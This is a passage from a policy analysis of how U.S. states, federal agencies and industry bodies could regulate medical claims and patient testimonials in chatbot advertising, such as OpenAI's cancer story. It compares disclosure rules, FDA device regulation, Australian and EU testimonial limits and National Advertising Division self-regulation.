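A new rule could apply whenever an advertisement states or implies that software can identify an illness, judge how urgent it is or help choose a treatment. Beside the claim, the company would have to say how the product performed on a specified test, how it is known to fail and what results users can generally expect. Blake's story about organizing medical records wouldn't trigger the rule.

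Congress or a state could pass such a law, or the FTC could write a rule, as it did for home insulation. The FTC would first need reason to believe that the deceptive or unfair practice was widespread. That could be difficult if it had brought no cases, so it might have to enforce the existing law first.

OpenAI could keep Bannon's story but would have to place beside it a balance statement like the one drafted earlier. The statement would name the model and the test date.

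The rule would have to fit with existing law. If OpenAI wrote "we don't know how often this happens" beside a story implying that ChatGPT finds missed illnesses, it would be admitting that it lacked evidence for the implied claim. Under *POM Wonderful*, that admission might be enough to keep the ad from being deceptive if it changed what readers concluded. The rule should therefore say that disclosure doesn't excuse an unsupported claim. Otherwise companies could claim almost anything and add a sentence saying they had no proof.

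The other conflict is with device law. Companies have a reason not to publish how often their chatbots miss an illness, because the FDA could treat the disclosure as evidence of a diagnostic purpose. Neither the FTC nor a state could change that, but the FDA could promise not to treat required disclosures this way, or Congress could prohibit it from doing so. Without such protection, many companies would probably delete their patient stories to avoid publishing the figures.

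Testing could be expensive for a start-up, which has fewer users to spread the cost across. A public agency could reduce the cost by running one standard test for everyone. It would have to keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, because developers could otherwise train their models on the answers. A small company could also avoid the cost by not making diagnostic claims.

Some companies would probably try to evade the rule. They might replace "finds what doctors miss" with "helps you ask better questions" and use a dramatic story to imply the original claim. They might also let enthusiastic customers make the strongest claims. The rule should therefore cover implied claims and any story a company publishes, pays for or features, including on educational sites such as OpenAI Academy.

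The hardest problem is that researchers don't agree on how to measure a chatbot's medical skill, as the dispute over the ChatGPT Health test showed. An official number based on a poor test could mislead readers more than giving no number would, and a court might consider the number controversial.

The rule could begin with cases on which every member of a panel of emergency physicians agrees, such as a stroke with obvious symptoms. The company would report the number of failures, the number of cases and the test format. It could answer "not measured" to questions that no test can yet settle. Such a test would probably make chatbots look better than they are, because obvious emergencies are the easiest to recognize. The disclosure would therefore have to say that the test used only clear cases.

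### Whether states could act alone

Any state that adopted such a rule could face federal pressure. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI companies disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money.

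The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The president's advisers must send Congress proposed legislation, which should spare state laws on child safety, data centers and the government's own use of AI. The order doesn't mention health marketing.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, so state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them (ZwillGen, *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws*, 2025). Congress had not overridden them by late November 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). States were increasingly passing AI laws despite Trump's order (ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026).

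Federal pressure can still affect state law. After xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's broad AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a weaker, notice-based one before any court had ruled. The FTC also argues in its proposed policy statement that federal law overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replies that the agency has no power to override state law. The FTC's theory would fit a health disclosure rule poorly, because requiring a company to publish accurate test results doesn't make it deceive anyone.

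Congress could create a more lasting obstacle. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in three areas, including transparency about risk. A state rule on disclosing what chatbots get wrong might fall into that area. But the bill would preserve laws that apply to businesses generally. Broadband Breakfast reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, has also proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

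States therefore have a good reason to write the rule as a health-advertising law that covers every product marketed for detecting illness, including apps without AI. Such a law would also be easier to defend under *NIFLA* because it wouldn't single out one group of speakers. But a law broad enough to cover blood-pressure monitors and mole-checking apps would attract more opponents.

### Treating chatbots as medical devices

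The FDA could treat ChatGPT's medical function as a device because of how OpenAI promotes it. To make OpenAI put warnings in its advertisements, the agency would also have to restrict the device.

If the FDA did both, the Bannon page would have to state ChatGPT's approved uses and relevant warnings, and Bannon's experience would have to fit those uses. If the agency had authorized ChatGPT only to explain test results, OpenAI probably couldn't publish a story in which ChatGPT suggested a possible diagnosis.

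The FDA couldn't extend the fair-balance rule to chatbots by itself, because the statute behind that rule covers only prescription drugs. Even for drugs, the agency can't change what Congress has required. Turow, Dunn and Florence argue in *Joint FDA/HHS Initiative Targeting Direct-to-Consumer Pharmaceutical Advertising Garners Much Attention* that the FDA can't abolish the short "major statement" of risks in drug commercials without new legislation, and they expect drug companies to raise First Amendment defenses against any new rule.

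Device regulation would cost small developers far more than any other option. OpenAI could afford lawyers, clinical studies and a quality-control system, but a five-person start-up probably couldn't. As of September 2026, there was also no earlier approval of a generative AI device for a small company to follow.

A company might also avoid FDA regulation by changing its marketing but not its product. OpenAI could delete its patient stories and repeat that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis, while ChatGPT kept giving the same answers. After the WHOOP letter, OpenAI couldn't be sure this would work, because the FDA also looks at design. Even if it did work, readers who had already learned from the stories to use ChatGPT for diagnosis would keep doing so.

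Opponents would say device regulation could take useful advice away from people who have no doctor, to fix what is partly an advertising problem. The FDA could largely avoid this by making its leniency conditional, as it does for wellness products. It could decline to enforce device requirements against a general chatbot if the maker published specified test results and put the main risks in its health advertisements. This would achieve much of what a disclosure rule would, without a new statute. But a later commissioner could withdraw the policy, and courts couldn't easily force the agency to enforce it.

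### Restricting testimonials, as in Australia and Europe

Australia restricts health testimonials more tightly than the United States. Its Therapeutic Goods Advertising Code covers medicines and medical devices advertised to the public. The code allows a testimonial only if the advertiser has verified the person's account and the result is typical. People who make or sell the product, or whom the company has paid for a testimonial, can't give one. Advertisers also generally need the regulator's permission to refer to serious diseases.

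If these rules applied to ChatGPT, OpenAI would need permission to mention Bannon's cancer and would have to show that her experience was typical. It probably couldn't use the story told by its employee Ayrin Santoso, even if it disclosed that Santoso works there.

The European Union focuses on misleading claims about devices, regardless of who makes the claims. Article 7 of its Medical Device Regulation forbids advertisers from misleading users about what a device is for, how safe it is or how well it works. They may not suggest that it has functions it lacks or promote it for uses outside its stated purpose. They must also tell users about any likely risk of using it as intended. This requirement comes close to fair balance, though the risk doesn't have to be as prominent as the benefits.

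Neither set of rules automatically covers a general-purpose chatbot, because both depend on whether the maker intends it for a medical purpose. Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching the last mile?*, give the example of a wooden popsicle stick, which is a food accessory unless someone sells it as a tongue depressor. They list general-purpose chatbots as the standard example of software outside the EU's device rules. A chatbot that gives patients personal medical advice may fall under those rules. If it informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it belongs in Class IIa or higher, which requires clinical evidence, a quality-management system and an outside review.

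The EU also considers promotional material when it decides what a product is for. OpenAI's patient stories could therefore help bring ChatGPT under Article 7, as they could under American device law. But device rules have had little effect on chatbots. As of September 2024, none of 1,055 customized health chatbots had approval as a medical device in the EU, the United States or Australia, although 59% presented themselves as medical experts, according to research that Marsfeldt and colleagues cite.

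Congress or a state could adopt the restrictions without the device requirement, for example by forbidding AI companies to publish any testimonial about finding or treating an illness. OpenAI would have to take down the Bannon article or cut it to a description of what ChatGPT can do. Complying would cost little, but a start-up would lose one of the few forms of promotion it can afford. Companies could also evade the rule easily. OpenAI could replace the stories with claims like "better than clinician level," or its executives could tell the stories in interviews.

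A complete ban on testimonials would probably be unconstitutional. It would cover even true and typical ones, and a court would ask why the government hadn't tried disclosure first. The D.C. Circuit struck down the two-trial rule largely because it might have kept truthful health information from consumers. The evidence for a ban is also mixed, since adding testimonials to drug websites that already explained the benefits didn't make the drugs seem more effective.

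Supporters of a ban could reply that patients could still tell their own stories, and that a ban would only stop the company from choosing a dozen successes from millions of conversations. They could add that readers may forget a disclosed success rate but remember Bannon's story. This is a good argument for limiting testimonials, but it supports the Australian approach better than a ban, because requiring a testimonial to be typical prevents the company from choosing only its luckiest patients.

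### Letting the industry regulate itself

The advertising industry already reviews AI claims through the National Advertising Division (NAD), which decides whether companies can support what they advertise, usually after a competitor complains. The lawyer Gonzalo Mon describes several of the NAD's decisions in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True*.

One NAD decision concerned a refrigerator maker's claim that its AI "automatically recognizes" the food inside. It recognized only 37 items, and only when they were unpackaged or in clear containers. In a Google video, the Gemini model seemed to respond to speech and live video, but the company had used still images and typed prompts. NAD doubted that a brief notice about shortened sequences corrected the impression, and Google unlisted the video. NAD also told Microsoft to disclose important limits on its Copilot assistant,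 but not trivial ones. This distinction is sensible because listing a drug's minor side effects can make its serious ones seem less severe.

The closest case to a health chatbot involved a smart baby monitor. Its maker had told parents they could "rest easy" because its AI would detect a child standing or moving. NAD found that the claims implied a promise of safety, which small, poorly documented tests couldn't support, and recommended that the company drop them. NAD would probably take a similar view of a page implying that ChatGPT catches missed cancers, and might ask OpenAI to remove the words "uncover thyroid cancer" or disclose prominently how little evidence there is. But none of the cases Mon describes involved a patient's testimonial.

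NAD can't fine companies or order them to comply, but it can refer a case to the FTC if a company refuses. Apple changed how it advertised unfinished AI features after an NAD decision, but the larger threat came from consumers' lawsuits, which it agreed to settle for $250 million. NAD also depends heavily on competitors to bring challenges, and Google may not want to challenge OpenAI's patient stories if it hopes to publish similar ones.

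Alternatively, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic could agree on a voluntary code. They might promise to publish a risk statement beside every patient story, run the same test on each major model and report the results. The companies could start within months, and private promises raise no First Amendment problem. Small developers could decide whether joining was worth the cost. Any company could decline to join, but one that broke a public promise to follow the code could face an FTC deception case.

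It is hard to trust companies to write their own warnings, because "ChatGPT can make mistakes" fulfills the same promise as a useful warning and drives away fewer customers. Large companies might also choose a test that smaller rivals couldn't afford. But a voluntary code could be worth trying if outside researchers chose the test and the companies let them compare different warnings on real users. The results would show which warnings change what people believe, and lawmakers would need that evidence anyway to defend a mandatory rule in court.

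### The options side by side

| Option | Trigger | Who must act | Change to the Bannon page | Cost to small developers | Ease of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing law, with guidance | A misleading claim or testimonial | FTC or state attorneys general | Narrow the cancer claim; support the implied claim or give typical results | Low | Easy while cases are rare |
| Disclosure rule | A claim to find illness, judge urgency or guide treatment | Congress, FTC or a state | Add test results, main failures and typical results | Moderate; low with a public test | Moderate |
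| Device regulation | An intended medical use | FDA; Congress for full fair balance | Keep to approved uses and add warnings, if the FDA restricts the device | High | Moderate; a company can change its marketing and keep the product |
| Ban on health testimonials | Any patient story about finding or treating illness | Congress or a state | Remove the story | Low to comply, but a loss of cheap promotion | Easy, through other kinds of claim |
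| Australian-style limits on testimonials | A patient story used in promotion | Congress or a state | Verify the story and show that it is typical, or remove it | Moderate | Easy, through other kinds of claim |
| Self-regulation | A complaint to NAD, or a company's own promise | NAD or the companies | Narrow the claim or add a voluntary risk statement | Low | Very easy; a company can refuse to take part |
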